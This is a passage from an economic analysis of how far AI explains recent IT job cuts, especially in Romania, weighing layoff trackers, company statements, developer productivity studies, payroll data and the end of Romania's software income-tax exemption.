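A single plan may explain much of the November rise. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 cuts, the most of any state. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger attributed them to AI, the plan accounted for well over half of the month's AI total. CME Group warns that the report does not separate cuts due soon from later ones.

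Challenger's staff sort announcements by the reason the employer gives, so the count is not an independent measure of cause, as Human Resources Director points out. The count also depends heavily on the sorting rule, because a company might cite weak sales, a simpler structure and AI in the same statement, and staff could reasonably file it under any of the three.

The tracker Layoffs.fyi gives a far higher figure, with 78% of the companies in its data citing a need to refocus on AI, according to *Monday.com звільняє сотні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). But that is a percentage of companies, all of them in technology, while Challenger counts jobs across all industries. Technology companies announced 171,501 cuts in Challenger's first ten months. If every AI cut had been at one of them, AI would account for 71% of technology cuts, so the gap between the two sources may be smaller than it appears.

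Total announced job cuts fell by 41% in the year to November, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Government cuts dropped by 92% to 23,794, which implies nearly 300,000 a year earlier. Excluding government, the total fell by about 23%. Technology cuts rose by 16%. Some sceptics cite the overall fall, but the data on jobs are a better reason for doubt. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that those data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

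The American figure of 20% can't be used to estimate how many of Romania's 2,500 lost posts were due to AI. It covers retailers, hospitals and charities as well as software companies, and few of the employers known to have cut jobs in Romania cited AI.

### What the companies' wording reveals

Companies on lists of "AI layoffs" describe quite different events. *Monday.com і ще 20 ІТ компаній* (Сизов, 2026) collects their statements. The internet services company Cloudflare cut about 1,100 people, a fifth of its staff, while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive said most were "measurers", meaning middle managers and finance, legal and audit staff. Growing revenue makes it less likely that Cloudflare presented ordinary cuts as AI cuts, but the layoffs are weak evidence that AI replaces programmers.

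GitLab and Cisco linked their job cuts to funding AI. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, said it dismissed about 350 people to pay for AI infrastructure. Cisco's finance chief described almost 4,000 job cuts as a shift of resources towards areas that included AI, and said savings were not the main aim. *‘Painful Decision’* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Monday.com's co-founder said the company's decision to cut jobs "was not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI".

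Job cuts can't pay for much of the spending on data centres, even at the largest companies, where the funding claim looks strongest. Сизов cites a July Financial Times analysis which found that American technology companies had cut almost 140,000 jobs since January. Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft made nearly 50,000 of those cuts while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. At an assumed $200,000 a year for each job, 50,000 cuts would save $10 billion a year, or 5% of a $200 billion building programme. The cuts may still reassure investors who worry about the spending.

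In Romania this claim is relevant mainly to captive centres such as Oracle's, because outsourcing firms don't build data centres. Those firms may still lose work if a client pays for its AI projects out of its budget for outside engineers.

### Why share prices don't settle the cause

The Financial Times also found that shares in companies that cited AI as a factor in job cuts trailed the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, by almost 10% over the 30 trading days after the announcement. Сизов takes this as a sign that investors don't fully believe the companies' explanations. If AI really let a company do the same work with fewer people, its profits and share price should rise.

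But many of these companies were already in trouble. Monday.com's shares had fallen by more than half in 2026, and *monday.com Cuts 20% of Its Workforce* (Law, 2026) describes its layoffs as a response to that pressure. In February, two reporters with no coding background had used an AI tool to build a working imitation of its main product in a morning. An investor could believe AI had made Monday.com's staff more productive and still sell the shares, because AI had also made its product easier to copy.

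The Nasdaq is also a problematic benchmark because companies that sell chips and computing power for AI carry great weight in it, so an ordinary software company could trail it without announcing any layoffs. A fairer test would compare each company with similar software firms that made no cuts. It would also exclude announcements made alongside quarterly results, since disappointing sales could explain a fall in the share price.

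A smaller count by the broadcaster CNBC is even less conclusive. According to TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), shares fell at 13 of 23 large American companies (56%) after they announced AI-related layoffs, by 25% on average. Thirteen is close to the half one would expect by chance.

The share-price results weaken one motive for relabelling job cuts as AI-driven. Mentioning AI often failed to lift share prices, though managers may not have known that in advance.

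### How much more programmers produce with AI

AI can replace IT workers only if it lets fewer people do the same work. The most quoted evidence that it doesn't came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could.

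METR (2026) has since reported a larger trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits the reduction was 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

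METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed the work AI would have helped with most. Other developers refused to take part. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 earlier, which gave developers less reason to agree to work without AI.

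In larger experiments, Cui and colleagues gave an AI coding assistant to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, the services company Accenture and a third large American firm, with 4,867 developers in all. Completed tasks rose by 26% on average. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), which summarises the result, adds that the gain was concentrated among juniors. Seniors who knew their code well had little or no measurable gain.

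Accenture is the closest of the three to a Romanian outsourcing firm, because it sells its engineers' work to clients. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a smaller increase in weekly pull requests at Accenture (7.5% to 8.7%) than at Microsoft (12.9% to 21.8%). A pull request is a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the product.

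Those experiments tested assistants that complete lines of code or answer questions. By 2026 many engineers were using agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied their introduction at Microsoft. It compared the number of pull requests merged by engineers who began using an agent in the week of 5 January with a prediction of how many they would have merged without it, based on the record of colleagues who never adopted one. Over the next 115 days the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%.

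The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so this was not a randomised trial. To check for hidden differences, the researchers repeated the test as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, and found no significant effect at that false date. The gain also came on top of whatever engineers already got from older AI tools. However, the researchers work for a company that sells such tools, and merged pull requests are an imperfect measure of useful work, since splitting one change into three small ones would raise the count.

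If the amount of work stayed fixed, a 24% gain would let 81 engineers do what 100 did before. With Accenture's gain, the same work would take 92 or 93. For seven people to do the work of ten, as in the hypothetical team used earlier to compare Endava's contracts, the gain would have to be 43%, well above the average in any of these studies. But the Microsoft data end in April 2026, so engineers with newer models may have come closer to 43% by the autumn.

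Developers spend some of the time AI saves them on checking and repairing code. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports measurements by the analytics company Faros AI from 22,000 developers, whose individual gains persisted up to May 2026. Over the same period, code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. A client who pays for working software rather than code may therefore need more people than the pull-request figures imply.

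Higher output also doesn't have to mean fewer jobs. Several Microsoft engineers said they now took on changes they would previously have skipped. Averaging the studies would help little, because researchers measure productivity in so many ways. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures in the literature, while a typical study used only five. They concluded that AI assistants can help but the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings.

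### Young workers on American payrolls

Payroll records test this more directly, because they show how employment has changed in jobs exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

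The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a 19% fall in jobs. If each group started with 1,000 young workers and the less exposed group grew to 1,100, the exposed group would have 891. The figure also covers all exposed occupations, not just programming.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. The obvious problem is timing. Bernard, an economist at the job site Indeed, told Fortune (2025) that "the plunge in tech hiring started before the new AI age", although employers began asking for more experience only later. Indeed also found that entry-level jobs at technology companies fell most sharply in marketing, administration and personnel, not in programming.

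The first version of the paper controlled for other economic shocks, and the gap has widened steadily since then. A slump left over from 2022 should have faded by June 2026, or at least stopped growing. This is only a partial answer, because employers may have cut back on beginners for another reason, such as high borrowing costs, and exposed occupations may happen to employ more beginners.

The study fits Romania's scarcity of junior openings better than it fits the layoffs. The press count covers people who already had jobs, many with years of experience, and the American data show no comparable gap for them.

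### Whether the results carry over to outsourced work

Outsourced engineers could gain more or less from AI than the people in these studies. The developers in METR's study had a median of ten years' experience and mostly worked on code they knew well. An engineer in Cluj who moves to a new client's system every year has more to gain from a tool that can explain unfamiliar code. But a bank may forbid outside engineers from using AI on its systems, and its approval process may take longer than the programming.

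The larger difference is that AI can remove an outsourced job even if nobody in Romania uses AI. A German insurer, for example, might have 20 engineers of its own and five from an outsourcing firm in Iași. If AI raises the output of the insurer's own engineers by 24%, as at Microsoft, they can do the work of 24.8 people, and the insurer can let the contract lapse without dismissing any of its employees. The five engineers in Iași are left waiting for a new assignment, and their employer correctly reports that a client ended a project.

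Low use of AI by Romanian companies is little evidence of how much AI contributed to the cuts, because surveys of AI use cover the companies' own operations, while clients abroad make most of the decisions behind the cuts. A Romanian employer may not know the cause either, since a client such as an insurer may say only that it is reducing its outside spending.

Endava is a partial exception. Its managers admitted that AI was reducing revenue, which is the best evidence of replacement by AI at any employer of Romanian engineers.

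### The end of the tax exemption

Among explanations other than AI, Romanian employers raise tax most often. Romania taxes personal income at 10%, but for years qualifying software employees paid no income tax on their salaries. Law 296/2023 limited the exemption to the first 10,000 lei of gross monthly pay from November 2023 and set it to expire at the end of 2028. The government then abolished it from 1 January 2025 through Emergency Ordinance 156/2024, published the day before.

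The cost depends on the salary. Employees pay 35% of gross pay in social contributions, so on 10,000 lei the taxable part is 6,500 lei and the tax is 650 lei. An engineer at that level lost 10% of take-home pay in January 2025. One who earned 20,000 lei lost 650 lei in November 2023 and another 650 lei in January 2025, about 5% each time. (These sums leave out personal deductions and changes to pension contributions.)

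Employers could let their staff bear the loss in take-home pay or raise gross pay to cover it. To compensate staff fully for the January 2025 change, they would have had to raise gross pay by 11% at 10,000 lei and 5.6% at 20,000 lei. The industry's average labour cost of €24 an hour in 2024 corresponds roughly to the higher salary. An increase of 5.6% would take it to about €25.30, still below Poland's €26 but further above Bulgaria's €22. A foreign client comparing offers would notice the increase, though it is smaller than the gains from AI at Microsoft.

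Only about half of Romania's IT specialists had received the exemption, according to the earlier ANIS study. The timing also fits a tax effect only loosely. The wave of dismissal notices in Iași came within seven months of the change, but IT companies as a whole probably added jobs in 2025. The effect may have been delayed, since clients usually can't move a project mid-contract. The tax can't explain worldwide cuts such as Oracle's, which affected a smaller share of staff in Romania than in the group as a whole.

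Later tax rises affected different people. The tax on dividends rose from 10% to 16% in January 2026. A contractor who invoices through a company and pays out the profit as dividends now keeps 84 lei of every 100 instead of 90, and would need about 7% more profit to take home the same amount. The standard rate of value-added tax (VAT) rose from 19% to 21% in August 2025. Outsourcing firms generally don't charge Romanian VAT to business clients abroad, so that increase matters more to a retailer like eMAG.

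### Demand, relocation and the car industry

Weak demand is better supported as a cause than falling prices, since Endava billed fewer days at fairly stable rates. Romania's IT exports still grew in 2025, so demand was not weak everywhere. AI may also have contributed to the weak demand, because a client who expects software to become cheaper has a reason to wait a year before ordering it. To the outsourcing firm, this would look like an ordinary delay.

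Job losses follow a different pattern when clients take work in-house. If a bank ends its outsourcing contract and hires the same people for its own centre in Bucharest, the outsourcing firm reports a cut but Romania loses no jobs. If the bank gives the work to staff in its home country instead, the jobs leave Romania. Headcounts by type of employer would help distinguish these cases, but layoff announcements don't include them.

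There is little sign that Endava, Oracle or Bosch moved the lost jobs to cheaper countries. But a multinational can also relocate work without layoffs, by opening its next team in India instead of Romania. No tracker could count the future jobs Romania loses this way.

The car industry's troubles are the clearest cause unrelated to AI, and they may account for a large part of the press count of job cuts if it includes Aumovio's. Carmakers that sell fewer cars or delay new models need less software from their suppliers, whether or not engineers use AI to write it. Automation may have influenced which jobs Aumovio chose to cut, but nothing in its announcement supports attributing a large share of the cuts to AI.

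### A comparison that could separate the causes

Economists could estimate how much of the loss came from Romania's tax change by comparing IT employment in Romania, Poland and Bulgaria before and after January 2025, a method called difference-in-differences. Poland and Bulgaria also sell software work to Western European clients, and their engineers gained access to the same AI tools at the same time, but the end of the tax exemption affected only Romania.

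Suppose employment at IT companies had fallen by 3% in Romania two years after the change and by 1% in the other two countries. The tax would then be the leading explanation for the extra two percentage points. The 1% that all three lost would reflect causes they share, including AI and weak demand. If employment had fallen equally in all three, the tax would probably have mattered little.

It helps the comparison that employers had almost no time to act before the tax change took effect. But the comparison would need to begin before November 2023, when Romania capped the exemption, and Romania, Bulgaria and Poland should have followed similar trends until then. Bulgaria's adoption of the euro in January 2026 could also have attracted clients regardless of Romanian tax. If companies moved jobs from Romania to Bulgaria, the gap between the two countries would exaggerate Romania's loss, since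 each move would lower Romania's total and raise Bulgaria's. Poland's total would be less sensitive to such moves because its industry is larger.

Separating the effect of AI from that of weak demand requires a second comparison, within companies. A fall in orders should reduce work for network engineers and hardware testers as well as for programmers, while AI should mainly reduce the tasks it does well, such as routine coding and writing tests. Researchers could track these groups by age and occupation, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with American payrolls. They would also need to compare the result with an earlier downturn, because firms tend to stop hiring juniors in downturns even when no new technology is involved.

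Romania's register of employment contracts could supply the data if it records each person's occupation, employer and pay consistently. Researchers could then compare software employees who had the exemption with colleagues who never qualified, and analyse suppliers to the car industry separately. They would still need information from clients to identify contracts that ended because AI had made the client's own engineers more productive.
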